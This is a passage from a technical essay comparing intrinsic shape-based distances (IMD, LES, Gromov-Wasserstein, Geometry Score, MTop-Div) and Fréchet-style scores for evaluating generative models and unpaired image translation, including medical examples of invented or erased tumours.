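The first test used tori, or doughnut shapes, in three and four dimensions. The researchers shrank the smallest radius of each torus in steps. As the four-dimensional torus gets thinner, it approaches the original three-dimensional torus, so a good measure should give a smaller distance between them. The distance between the original three-dimensional torus and its thinned copy should grow, because the copy approaches a circle.

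LES and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance both followed the expected pattern, LES over a wider range of radii. The original IMD responded mainly to the difference in dimension and was insensitive to small changes in radius. But when the researchers recalculated IMD from LES's eigenvalues, it followed the pattern too. IMD's weakness in this test therefore seems to come largely from its neighbour graph or its estimate of the trace, and less from using the heat trace as a summary.

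The second test used gene activity in about 250,000 mouse cells, collected at 39 times over 18 days as the cells developed. Measuring a cell destroys it, so no cell appears at two times. Each time point became a separate dataset of 2,000 to 12,000 cells, and the test was whether datasets closer in time also had smaller LES and IMD distances between them. When each time point had its own random selection of 1,200 to 1,500 genes out of 1,500, the correlation between distance and difference in time was 0.69 for LES and 0.27 for IMD.

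This is a large gap, but the mismatch between gene sets was mild. Two random selections of average size would share about 1,200 genes, and a researcher who knew the gene names could compare the cells on those. With the full set of genes at every time point, LES had only a slightly higher correlation than the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which is still a good result because LES ignores positions and the Wasserstein distance uses them.

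The third test concerned few-shot learning, in which a program learns to recognise new image categories from a handful of labelled examples. Such programs do poorly when a new task is too unlike their training tasks. Shnitzer and colleagues measured how far each new task was from the training tasks, then correlated that distance with the program's accuracy. A useful distance should give a correlation close to −1. They used two image sets, FC100 and CIFAR-FS, with one, five or ten labelled examples per category. The table gives averages over 20 trials.

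| Distance | FC100, 1 example | FC100, 5 | FC100, 10 | CIFAR-FS, 1 example | CIFAR-FS, 5 | CIFAR-FS, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LES | −0.934 | −0.945 | −0.935 | −0.671 | −0.698 | −0.657 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | −0.919 | −0.921 | −0.914 | −0.677 | −0.672 | −0.582 |
| IMD | −0.184 | −0.303 | −0.210 | −0.151 | −0.015 | −0.032 |
| Wasserstein | 0.739 | 0.605 | 0.579 | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.180 |

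IMD's correlations varied by 0.2 to 0.3 between trials, so on CIFAR-FS they are hard to tell from zero. LES did about as well as the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which was orders of magnitude slower. The Wasserstein distance, which compares positions, gave correlations with the wrong sign, even though all the tasks shared one feature space in which positions were meaningful.

The strong results on FC100 may be easier to achieve than they look. Some of the new tasks came from the training categories, where accuracy was above 90%. Others came from unfamiliar categories, where accuracy was 38% with one example, or from mixtures of the two. A distance that only separated familiar from unfamiliar categories would therefore have a strongly negative correlation with accuracy. CIFAR-FS is the harder test because its unfamiliar categories are more like the training ones, and all the distances did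 worse on it.

LES's own designers ran all three tests. On the tori, they ran IMD with its default settings and report that other settings made no significant difference. The tests are good evidence that LES is more sensitive than IMD to moderate differences in shape, but none of them used separately trained word vectors.

### What these summaries leave out

Different shapes can have the same eigenvalues. The three four-point graphs below show how two summaries fail in different cases. In the star, one central point is linked to each of the other three.

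| Graph | Steps between the six pairs of points | Eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| Square ring | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Triangle with a fourth point attached | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0.77, 1.5, 1.73 |
| Star | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |

The ring and the triangle with its extra point have the same list of distances, but their eigenvalues differ. The ring and the star have different lists of distances but the same eigenvalues, so the IMD between them is exactly zero, and LES would also be zero if calculated from these eigenvalues. Shnitzer and colleagues argue that smooth shapes with equal spectra usually need careful construction and are rare in practice. That is reasonable for large datasets, where thousands of eigenvalues are unlikely to match exactly. The more common problem is probably the one in the three-point example, where the bound is above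 zero but much smaller than the true distance.

IMD also loses information when it builds the graph. Every link counts as 1, however long it is, so IMD ignores more than overall size. In the drawing of a ring of dots around a tight clump, each dot's five nearest neighbours lie in its own group if the groups are large enough and the empty band is wide enough. If we move the clump outside the ring, no link changes, and the IMD between the two drawings is zero apart from estimation error. Their Gromov-Wasserstein distance is above zero because the distances between the clump and the ring have changed. LES also ignores overall size, since it divides by the median squared distance, but it uses the relative distances between groups.

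The graph also depends on the number of neighbours. If three points in a row are each linked to their two nearest neighbours, they form the same graph as the triangle, whereas linking each to one neighbour gives a path. Tsitsulin and colleagues chose five neighbours partly to keep the graph connected. They cite a result that a graph of randomly scattered points is connected when the number of neighbours is at least log n / log 7, which for five neighbours holds up to 16,807 points. Their graphs were connected at every sample size they tested, but points in well-separated clusters can form disconnected graphs at any size.

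Sample size affects IMD in two ways. First, the heat trace starts at the number of points, so two samples of different sizes from the same source have different raw traces. NVIDIA corrects this by dividing by the number of points, and using equal sample sizes would also correct it. Second, as a sample grows, a point's five nearest neighbours cover a smaller part of the shape. Tsitsulin and colleagues accept that the estimate is biased but found that it changed little with sample size on two sets of photographs. In the torus test, Shnitzer and colleagues found that LES changed least with sample size among the distances they compared.

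A user may not know which property of the data a high IMD reflects. *MAYA* (2025), a benchmark for password-guessing programs, reports unexpectedly high IMD values for several models. The researchers repeated the analysis with ten million generated passwords and found that IMD was highly sensitive to password length and increased as the gap between generated and real lengths grew. The difference in length is real, but a histogram would show it more directly.

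### Newer distances

Recent work tries to keep more of the information in the Gromov-Wasserstein distance without searching for a matching. Xu and Wu extend the comparison of distance lists from pairs of points to larger groups. To compute their Distance-Matrix Wasserstein statistic, they draw a few points at random from one dataset and record all the distances among them in a small table. They do this many times for each dataset, then compare the two collections of tables. To save time, they can project the tables onto random directions and sort the results, much as MIND does with image features.

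With groups of two points, this is the earlier comparison of distance lists. Groups of three are enough to distinguish the square ring from the triangle with an extra point, because any three points of the ring have distances 1, 1 and 2, while the triangle's corners are all at distance 1 from each other.

Xu and Wu prove that the statistic never exceeds the Gromov-Wasserstein distance and approaches it as the groups grow. Neither IMD nor LES has a convergence guarantee like this. But the convergence guarantee is weak at the sizes people would use. For datasets of 1,000 points and groups of 12, with p = 1, the proven upper bound on the error is about eighteen times the largest distance in the data, while the Gromov-Wasserstein distance cannot exceed that largest distance. Larger groups also produce larger tables, which need more samples. In a test on noisy circles and ellipses, the gap from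 a reference value fell from about 0.031 with groups of two to about 0.017 with groups of twelve, but random variation remained visible.

Xu and Wu also tested the statistic on classifying graphs, such as molecules and social networks, in ten collections. NetLSD, an earlier method by Tsitsulin and others that uses heat traces of graphs, was more accurate than the new statistic on nine of them. It was also more accurate than an approximate Gromov-Wasserstein distance on three of the four collections where Xu and Wu ran both. So a tighter connection to the Gromov-Wasserstein distance does not guarantee better results on a practical task. But because graphs come with their links, this comparison does not test the step in which IMD builds links from points.

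Other groups have developed Mémoli's lower bounds further. *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenter Surrogates* (2026) uses the comparison of distance lists, on the grounds that such bounds keep much of the original distance's power to tell shapes apart. *A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* speeds up the point-by-point comparison with a distance that is equivalent to it as a metric. The point-by-point comparison separates the ring from the triangle with its extra point without using larger groups. Every point in the ring has one other point two steps away, while in the second graph the attached point has two and the corner it joins has none.

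Goomanee, Han and colleagues (2025) generalise LES in *Generalized infinite dimensional Alpha-Procrustes based geometries* by multiplying each squared difference in logarithms by a weight 1/(ω + ρ). Each position in the list has its own ω, set at random or learned from data, and ρ is a constant that limits how unequal the weights can be. If ρ is much larger than every ω, the weights are nearly equal and the distance is ordinary LES up to a constant factor. The researchers repeated the torus test and report better performance, particularly for datasets that differ in dimension and scale, though they call the experiments preliminary. Learned weights could help if a user has examples of datasets that should be close, but for language families those examples would be some of the family relationships that the distance was supposed to find.

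## Shape-based distances as judges of generative models

Real and generated images normally pass through the same feature extractor, so their features share coordinates and comparing them does not require a shape-based distance. Such a distance could still be useful if it caught errors that FID and KID miss. Tsitsulin and colleagues compared IMD with FID and KID in three experiments, two on generated data and one on blurred photographs. Their image generators, WGAN and WGAN-GP, are GAN designs from 2017.

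### A torus with points in the hole

In one experiment, the researchers trained two simple GANs to produce points on a three-dimensional torus. One GAN learned the shape well, while the other put some of its points inside the hole. Each point is three numbers, so the researchers didn't need an Inception network. The table gives each GAN's distances from the real torus.

| Distance | Good GAN | Bad GAN |
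|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.0053 ± 0.0007 | 0.0063 ± 0.0008 |
| KID | 0.0017 ± 0.0007 | 0.0026 ± 0.0008 |
| IMD | 9.0 ± 1.5 | 14.1 ± 2.2 |

All three distances rank the two GANs correctly on average, but the GANs' intervals overlap for the Fréchet distance and KID, and not for IMD. Tsitsulin and colleagues conclude that FID and KID cannot detect the fault. This is too strong, because two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. If these are 99% intervals for an average, like those in the paper's image experiment, the gap between the GANs is about 2.4 standard errors for the Fréchet distance, 2.1 for KID and 4.9 for IMD. All three gaps would then be significant at the 5% level, although IMD's is by far the clearest.

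A ring of radius 1 in the plane shows why the Fréchet distance responds so weakly to misplaced points. The ring's variance is 0.5 along each axis. If a generator places 10% of its points at the centre, the variance drops to 0.45, and the Fréchet distance is 2(√0.5 − √0.45)², or about 0.0026. Two samples of 1,000 points from the same perfect ring would differ by about that much by chance. With only 1% of the points at the centre, the distance is about a hundred times smaller.

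It is less clear that IMD responded to the hole itself. IMD depends mostly on links between neighbouring points, and the bad GAN may also have spread its points differently over the surface. The experiment compared only one pair of generators, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### WGAN against WGAN-GP

For the image experiment, the researchers trained a WGAN and a WGAN-GP on each of four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones and averaged the results over 100 runs.

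| Collection | IMD, WGAN | IMD, WGAN-GP | KID × 1,000, WGAN | KID × 1,000, WGAN-GP | FID, WGAN | FID, WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57.7 | 10.8 | 47.3 | 5.5 | 31.8 | 9.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 118.1 | 13.5 | 119.9 | 25.5 | 152.4 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.1 | 10.8 | 93.9 | 59.6 | 101.4 | 80.7 |
| CelebA | 10.1 | 2.8 | 217.3 | 92.7 | 205.6 | 85.6 |

WGAN-GP scores better on all three metrics in every collection. This is only mild support for IMD, because each collection compares just two models, and random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen. The experiment also cannot show that IMD adds anything to FID and KID, since all three agree every time.

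IMD and FID rank generators very differently across datasets. The WGAN trained on faces has an FID of 205.6, which indicates very poor images, but its IMD of 10.1 is slightly lower than that of the WGAN-GP trained on digits, whose FID is 9.0. Neither score is meant for comparing generators of different kinds of image, but a low IMD alone does not show that a generator is good.

The gaps between these generators are also very wide by later standards. StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, had an FID of 4.75 on another collection of faces. So the four comparisons do not test whether IMD can rank generators that are all good.

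### Is tolerance of blur a merit?

In the third experiment, which used no generator, Tsitsulin and colleagues blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs by increasing amounts and measured how far each blurred set was from the originals. They rescaled each metric so that the distance from CIFAR-10 to MNIST was 1, and used the distance to CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other categories, as a benchmark. FID and KID exceeded this benchmark at a light blur (σ = 1), while IMD exceeded it only at σ = 2.

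The researchers count this in IMD's favour. Light blur leaves the relations among the images mostly intact and doesn't change what they show, whereas CIFAR-100 contains different kinds of objects. On this view, FID and KID are too sensitive to surface texture. Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2021) report a similar case with chest X-rays in *Manifold Topology Divergence*. By FID, real X-rays of COVID patients were closer to real X-rays of people without COVID than to generated X-rays of COVID patients. They find this counterintuitive and suspect that FID is overly sensitive to textures.

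But someone judging image quality wants a score that reacts to blur, and Heusel and colleagues cited FID's steady rise with blur as evidence for the score. The "light" blur may also not be light. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so if σ is in pixels, as is usual, σ = 1 is equivalent to σ = 32 on a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, which any viewer would notice. The generated X-rays may simply have lacked realistic texture, which would explain the X-ray result without a fault in the score.

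The blur experiment had no human raters, so it cannot show which response is closer to people's judgement. Sensitivity to blur seems preferable when judging a generator whose pictures people will look at. Tolerance could be useful for studying how a dataset is organised, because camera sharpness is then a nuisance.

IMD may also be less sensitive to blur partly because it doesn't depend on the position of the features. Any shift that blur caused equally in the features of all images would affect FID and KID but not IMD.

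### The cost of ignoring position

Suppose that a set of real photographs is 90% cats and 10% dogs, and that in feature space the two animals form round clusters of equal width whose centres are 5 apart. A generator produces 10% cats and 90% dogs, with the same cluster widths and separation, so its feature cloud is a mirror image of the real one. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two clouds is zero, and so are IMD and LES apart from sampling error. The covariances also agree, but the means are 0.8 × 5 = 4 apart, so the Fréchet distance is 4² = 16.

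The problem is easy to produce exactly when a measure works on raw pixels, because several simple changes to a picture preserve all distances between pictures:

- adding the same watermark to every picture, which is a shift,
- turning every picture into its photographic negative, which reverses every pixel value,
- shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same order, which makes them all look like noise.

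An intrinsic distance on pixels gives a perfect score in all three cases. Barannikov and colleagues tested a less extreme case by comparing images of handwritten 5s with 5s flipped upside down, which look more like 2s. Flipping only reorders the pixels, so the two clouds have identical shapes, and IMD did not detect the difference. It also did not detect a change when the researchers moved one ring of points away from another.

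With features from a pretrained network, such exact copies are unlikely. The network processes an upside-down digit differently from an upright one, so the features of flipped images need not be a rotated copy of the original features. A generator trained on real images will also tend to place its outputs in roughly the right part of feature space. The practical risk is that an intrinsic distance misses part of the error, such as a colour cast or a shift in the proportions of different subjects. When real and generated images share coordinates, their positions are already known, and discarding them makes sense only in a score that supplements FID.

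### Geometry Score

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) reached the same conclusion about their own measure, Geometry Score, which predates IMD. Geometry Score counts loops in a dataset using persistent homology, which Draganov and Skiena later applied to languages.

1. Choose 64 points of a dataset at random as landmarks.
2. Link two landmarks if some point in the dataset is closer to both of them than to any other landmark, within a tolerance α. Fill in triangles by the same rule. Start at α = 0 and increase it.
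3. Record the share of the range of α during which the figure had no loops, one loop, two loops and so on.
4. Repeat with new landmarks, 10,000 times by default, and average the shares.
5. Do the same for the other dataset, subtract one set of shares from the other, square the differences and add them up.

For example, suppose a ring of points has one loop for half of the range and none for the other half, while a solid blob never has a loop. The score between them is (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.5. The shares for each dataset add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed 2.

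Geometry Score needs no shared coordinates because it only uses distances between points of the same dataset. It also needs no pretrained network, and Khrulkov and Oseledets applied it directly to pixels. On MNIST, a WGAN and a WGAN-GP both came very close to the real digits, with WGAN-GP slightly better for almost every digit. On CelebA, Khrulkov and Oseledets compared a normal GAN with one they had deliberately weakened until its faces showed almost no variety. The normal GAN scored 0.014, while the weakened one's score stayed high throughout training. The Inception Score did not show this difference.

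This kind of collapse is easy to detect because a set of near-identical images has hardly any shape. Khrulkov and Oseledets do not claim that the score matches human judgement of image quality. They point out that shifting a whole dataset leaves the score unchanged, and advise using it together with other metrics such as FID. The flipped digits show the same limitation, since the Geometry Score between the 5s and their upside-down versions is exactly 0.0.

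The score is also slow. One repetition took about 0.9 seconds on a laptop for a single MNIST digit, so the default 10,000 repetitions would take two and a half hours. Barannikov and colleagues tried to compute it for high-resolution faces and found that it took prohibitively long.

### Manifold Topology Divergence

Barannikov and colleagues designed Manifold Topology Divergence (MTop-Div) to compare the topology of two sets of points, P and Q, while still accounting for where the points lie. It detects structure in P that Q does not cover.

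1. Draw 1,000 points from P and 10,000 from Q.
2. Measure the distances within P and between P and Q. Set every distance within Q to zero, so that Q behaves as one solid piece.
3. Link points in order of increasing distance, and fill in a triangle once all three of its sides are present.
4. Record when each loop appears and disappears. A typical loop is a path that leaves Q, runs through points of P and returns to Q.
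5. Add up the lifetimes of all the loops, repeat with new samples between 10 and 100 times, and average.

If P and Q are the same set of points, there are no such loops and the score is zero. Barannikov and colleagues also prove that no loop can last longer than the largest distance from a point of P to its nearest point in Q. The score reflects structure that the generator has invented when P is the set of generated images, and structure that it has missed when P is the set of real images.

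MTop-Div needs shared coordinates because it measures distances between points of different sets. Shnitzer and colleagues list it with MMD among the measures that require both datasets to lie in the same space, with the same number of dimensions, so it would have been as useless as FID on the sixteen sets of word vectors. Shared coordinates also let it detect where a shape lies. The score between the 5s and the upside-down 5s was 6,154, and the score also changed when the researchers moved one ring away from the other.

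The researchers computed MTop-Div on pixels throughout, without a pretrained network. On faces, it ranked two StyleGAN models in the same order as FID. They ran each model with and without truncation, which improves the average image but reduces variety. The table gives the version of the score with generated images as P.

| Generator | Truncation | FID | MTop-Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | none | 4.75 | 162 |
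| StyleGAN | none | 8.25 | 234 |
| StyleGAN | 0.7 | 15.86 | 713 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.7 | 19.75 | 1,012 |

It is encouraging that two such different calculations agree, and these are the strongest generators in any of the tests. It is puzzling, though, that truncated faces got the worst scores. With generated images as P, the score should penalise invented faces, and truncated faces are more typical than usual. One possible reason is that real photographs are extremely sparse in pixel space. Truncated faces may then lie closer to one another than to any real photograph, and so form their own loops before they connect to the real set.

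MTop-Div was more informative on 3D shapes, where FID does not apply. Barannikov and colleagues trained a GAN on 6,778 three-dimensional models of chairs. Around the fiftieth round of training, the generated set suddenly spread far beyond the real one. MTop-Div was at its worst at that point, while three standard measures for such shapes kept improving. By the end of training, MTop-Div was worse than at the start, and a small classifier could tell generated chairs from real ones with 98% accuracy, which supports the poor MTop-Div score.

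### Comparing the measures directly

At a reviewer's request, Barannikov and colleagues added IMD to several of their experiments. One used a mixture of five Gaussian clusters. An original-style GAN learned all five, while a WGAN-GP covered only two, both poorly.

| Generator | Geometry Score | MTop-Div, generated as P | MTop-Div, real as P | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, five clusters | 1.087 | 0.081 | 0.149 | 13.87 |
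| WGAN-GP, two clusters | 1.083 | 0.562 | 0.206 | 2.65 |

Geometry Score hardly distinguished the two generators. IMD ranked the worse one well ahead, which is unsurprising because an extra or missing cluster barely changes it. MTop-Div ranked the generators correctly in both directions, but the gap was small with real images as P, the direction that should reveal missing clusters. This is probably because MTop-Div counts loops, while a missing cluster is a separate piece. The same method can also record pieces, and the paper describes how each dropped cluster then produces its own long-lasting feature.

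In another test, the researchers altered CIFAR-10 images in five ways, such as dropping categories or adding noise, and checked whether each score rose with the amount of damage. The average rank correlation was 0.89 for MTop-Div, 0.55 for IMD and 0.36 for Geometry Score. They say FID also performed well but don't give its figure, so the test does not show that MTop-Div improves on FID for ordinary photographs.

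They also trained their own WGANs and WGAN-GPs on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the WGAN had an FID of 154.6 and the WGAN-GP 399.2, the reverse of the ranking that Tsitsulin and colleagues reported. Which model is better evidently depends on the training run, so a metric cannot be tested by whether it ranks one type of model above the other. MTop-Div agreed with FID on all four datasets, and IMD disagreed on one. Including the four earlier comparisons, IMD agreed with FID in seven of eight cases.

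Barannikov and colleagues invented MTop-Div and ran these comparisons themselves, as Tsitsulin and colleagues did with IMD. Each team found that its own measure performed better than the alternatives. But the failure on the flipped digits follows from the definition of an intrinsic distance, so it does not depend on who ran the test.

### Little use on diffusion models

There seem to be no published rankings of diffusion models by IMD, Geometry Score or MTop-Div from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work uses topology for other purposes. *Anatomica* (2025) generates anatomical structures with diffusion models and counts the pieces and holes in each sample. Its "topological precision" is the fraction of samples with the correct count, which can reveal a malformed organ but does not measure whether the samples are as varied as real anatomy. To evaluate the samples as a set, the paper uses measures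 such as a Fréchet distance on features that describe their form.

*The Density of Cross-Persistence Diagrams and Its Applications* (2026) develops the theory behind MTop-Div and describes it as a practical tool for assessing generative models, though the paper's own applications include point clouds, time series and the detection of AI-written text. *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes a measure of dataset diversity, names Geometry Score and TopP&R (2023) as earlier uses of persistent homology for evaluating generators. TopP&R estimates the regions that real and generated data occupy and computes precision and recall from them.

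Topological measures are used more to compare neural networks, whose internal features usually have no common coordinates. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, use them to trace which language models descend from which. They criticise RTD, an existing topological measure in that field, because its scores have no upper limit and depend on the sample size. MTop-Div has much the same problem. It sums the lifetimes of all the loops it finds, and its published values range from 0.08 for the Gaussian clusters to 6,154 for the flipped digits, so a score is hard to interpret without another generator's score on the same data and at the same sample size.

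## Unpaired image translation and lost correspondence

Image-to-image translation turns one kind of picture into another while keeping its content. For example, given a photograph of a horse, a program should produce a zebra in the same pose and field. In pathology, a program may take an image of tissue with one chemical stain and produce an image of the same tissue as it would look with another stain.

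Some image translation tasks have matched examples, such as an aerial photograph and a map of the same place. Translating horses into zebras has none, since no photograph shows the zebra that a particular horse should become. Unpaired translation methods therefore learn from two separate collections of images. Safayani, Mirzapour and colleagues (2025) review nearly seventy translation models in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation with Content Preserving Perspective* and call such collections "unaligned", which here means that the images have no matched counterparts, not that they are spatially misaligned. FID and KID compare the translated images with real images of the target kind.

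### Shuffled outputs and a flipped sign

Suppose a program turns 1,000 images of horses into convincing zebras, and someone then shuffles the results so that each horse is paired with a zebra made from a different horse. Almost every translation is now wrong, but FID and KID do not change because the set of outputs is the same. *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about the Wasserstein distance, but the argument also applies to any distance that compares two whole sets, including MIND, CMMD, IMD and MTop-Div.

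In unpaired image translation, FID and KID can be zero even when the program gets every answer wrong. This is the reverse of the failure on word vectors, where the scores could be large for point clouds with identical shapes.

For example, suppose the input is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct translation keeps the sign. One model keeps it and another flips it. Both models output −1 half the time and +1 half the time, so their output distributions are identical. The Fréchet distance between them is therefore 0, as are KID and every distance that uses higher moments.

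The difference appears when each input and its output form one point with two coordinates. The copying model gives the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the flipping model gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All the means are still zero. The covariance matrix has 1 in every entry for the copying model. For the flipping model it has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Each matrix has trace 2, and their product is the zero matrix, so

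FD = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0 = 4

The example also shows a weakness in CycleGAN, a popular training method. CycleGAN trains one generator for each direction, translates each image to the other kind and back, and penalizes any difference from the original. Flipping a sign twice restores it, so the flipping model receives no penalty. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, point out that this penalty does not guarantee a correct mapping, and that a translated image can carry encoded information that lets the second generator reconstruct the original.

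### Tumours that appear and disappear

Cohen and colleagues tested what happens when the source and target collections differ in content. They translated brain scans from one type of MRI, Flair, to another, T1. Half of the source scans showed tumours. They trained CycleGAN eleven times, raising the share of tumour scans in the target collection from 0% to 100%, and then translated 300 new scans, 53% of which showed tumours. A separate classifier judged whether each translation contained a tumour.

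The share of translated images showing a tumour rose with the share of tumour images in the target collection. CycleGAN removed tumours from patients' scans when no target image had one. It added tumours to scans of healthy brains when every target image had one. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact shares are uncertain, but its errors do not explain the trend. Cohen and colleagues made the mismatch deliberately extreme and call their example a caricature. They advised doctors not to interpret images translated this way directly.

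The researchers also trained two models on matched scans, so the tumour shares of the source and target collections rose together. A model that minimised only the error in each pixel showed the least bias, and failed mainly when it had seen no tumours in training.

The paper does not report FID, but the formula shows that FID would favour the wrong model. Suppose that a feature is 1 for scans with a tumour and 0 for healthy scans, and that half the source scans but none of the target scans have tumours. A faithful translation keeps the tumours, so the feature has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in its outputs, and their Fréchet distance to the target collection is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A model that erases every tumour has a distance of 0. Similarly, if most of the zebra photographs showed dry grassland, a horse-to-zebra model would get a better score if it also replaced the horse's green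 field.

Medical researchers still regard invented findings as a problem. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) warns that generative models can introduce false structures or remove clinically relevant ones, and cites the 2018 experiment as an example. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) adds that a reader may not be able to identify every invented feature without a reference image. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026), on reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, distinguishes artefacts that can be seen from the output alone from plausible details that are wrong for that patient and can be detected only by comparison with the true image.

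*HalluGen* (2025) found that realistic local errors can leave FID almost unchanged. It deliberately inserted realistic false structures while restoring degraded medical images. FID was comparable to that of a restoration method without the insertions, but the overlap between the tissue regions in the output and the true ones fell by 50% in the altered areas. The test covered restoration, not unpaired translation, and because the errors were deliberate, it doesn't measure how often they occur in practice.

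FID and KID also cannot identify which image is wrong. *M3-Score* (2026) lists the lack of per-image scores among their main limits in medicine. If an error moves the features of one image in a set of 1,000 by a distance s, the mean moves by s/1,000, and the first term of FID changes by a millionth of s². The effect on the spread is larger but still small, and sampling error would hide both.

### Low scores beside altered content

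Some recent papers report FID next to a measure of content, so readers can check whether the two agree. Yoshai and Shaked (2026), in *PRISM*, compared six methods on images of breast tissue. The task was to make frozen sections, which laboratories prepare quickly during surgery, look like permanent sections, which take longer. The methods may change the colours but should preserve the cell nuclei.

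A detector counted the nuclei in each output and its input, and the ratio of the two counts should be 1. The preservation score is 1 when the detector finds the same nuclei in both images.

| Method | FID | KID × 1,000 | Nuclei-count ratio | Nuclei preservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.8 | 24.7 | 0.93 | 0.582 |
| CUT | 56.1 | 32.7 | 1.26 | 0.691 |
| UNSB | 65.5 | 42.1 | 2.16 | 0.501 |
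| CycleGAN | 74.6 | 52.1 | 1.44 | 0.605 |
| SDEdit-style model | 139.5 | 119.8 | 0.82 | 0.380 |
| EGSDE | 171.5 | 162.5 | 3.32 | 0.216 |

UNSB, which translates images from one collection to the other in a few random steps, beat CycleGAN on both FID and KID even though it added more nuclei. Its outputs had more than twice as many nuclei as the inputs, while CycleGAN's had 1.44 times as many.

The measures agree in part, since EGSDE was worst on all four. PRISM was best on FID, KID and the ratio, but its training included an MMD on Inception features, so its lead on FID and KID is weaker evidence of quality than it appears.

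The same pattern appears with horses and zebras. *TReFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods using FID and DINO-Struct, which measures how much translation changes an image's layout. DINO-Struct uses the image network DINO to compute how similar each patch of an image is to every other patch, then compares these similarities between the input and the output. Lower is better for both scores. The table shows six of the methods.

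| Method, horse to zebra | FID | DINO-Struct |
|---|---|---|
| FlowEdit | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| TReFT (on Stable Diffusion 3.5) | 38.5 | 2.2 |
| Cycle-Diffusion | 38.6 | 6.0 |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 41.0 | 2.1 |
| DDIB | 44.4 | 13.1 |
| CycleGAN | 74.9 | 3.2 |

FlowEdit had the best FID of the twelve and the second-worst DINO-Struct. CycleGAN-Turbo had the best DINO-Struct and an FID only 4.5 points higher. Li and colleagues also trained their own model with and without the penalties that keep an output close to its input. Removing the penalties lowered FID from 38.3 to 37.9 but raised DINO-Struct from 2.7 to 7.6, so choosing by FID alone would have favored the version that changed the layout almost three times as much.

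Other papers report no measure of content. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *UniCycleFlow* that matching the target distribution is not enough to determine how each image should change, but their tables for ten translation tasks contain only FID and KID. Their evidence that the structure survived is sample images. Two of the tasks, aerial photographs to maps and the reverse, have paired test images, so the outputs could have been compared directly with the correct images. The test set for horses and zebras has only 120 horses and 140 zebras, which also makes small differences in FID unreliable.

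### Scores that reward doing nothing

DINO-Struct and the nuclei preservation score compare each output with its own input, so shuffling the outputs would make both scores much worse. However, a program can get a perfect score on either by returning the input unchanged. Yoshai and Shaked note that an exact copy has a nuclei preservation score of 1.

Some translation models return near-copies of their inputs. One of the training methods that Li and colleagues tested had a DINO-Struct of 1.1, better than any method in their main comparison, but an FID of 117.3 because it hardly changed the horses. When Yoshai and Shaked translated cats into dogs, CUT's outputs had a similarity of 0.87 to their inputs, against 0.36 for PRISM. CUT's "dogs" still looked like cats, and its FID of 162.3 was the worst of the six methods, against 76.9 for PRISM.

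PRISM has a setting that controls how much of the input the program keeps at the start of translation. As Yoshai and Shaked raised it from 0 to 1 on the cats, the similarity between input and output rose from 0.189 to 0.639, and FID worsened from 75.3 to 124.2. Neither measure is enough to choose the setting, because the choice depends on what counts as content. Safayani and colleagues divide translation tasks by whether the program should preserve all, part or none of the content. Changing a tissue stain should leave every nucleus in place, but turning a cat into a dog requires changing the shape of its face.

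A model that copies nuclei badly is less likely to get a good nuclei-count ratio, but lost and added nuclei can cancel out. If r is the ratio and m is the share of input nuclei that have a match in the output, the preservation score equals 2m/(1 + r), assuming it pools the nuclei of all images. For PRISM this gives m = 0.582 × 1.93/2, or about 0.56. PRISM therefore kept about 56 of every 100 input nuclei, lost 44 and added 37, even though its ratio of 0.93 is close to the ideal of 1. CUT kept about 78 and added 48. Some of these mismatches are probably detector errors, since a second detector gave PRISM a ratio of 1.12.

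Where a matched image exists, an evaluator can compare the output with that image instead of the input, so copying the input no longer improves the score. However, one input can have many valid translations. *One-to-Many* (2026), which generates several translations for each input, notes that the distance to a single reference penalises valid alternatives. For example, if the input is a drawing of a shoe and the reference photograph shows a red one, a blue shoe may be just as good an answer.

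### Fréchet distances on inputs and outputs together

DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, turned the calculation from the sign example into a score, the Fréchet Joint Distance (FJD).

1. Collect real pairs, each made of an input and its correct output.
2. Extract features from every output with Inception, and from every input with an encoder that suits it.
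3. Multiply the input features by a constant α and append them to the output features.
4. Do the same for inputs and generated outputs, then compute the Fréchet distance between the two sets of longer vectors.

A controlled test compared two copies of a set of 10,000 images of simple shapes, each paired with an input describing its shape. In the second copy, 30% of the images had their inputs swapped with those of images that differed in one property, such as position. FID stayed constant. FJD rose with the size of the error when the input was a box or an outline showing where the shape should be. When the input was only the shape's name, FJD also stayed constant, because a name does not specify a position.

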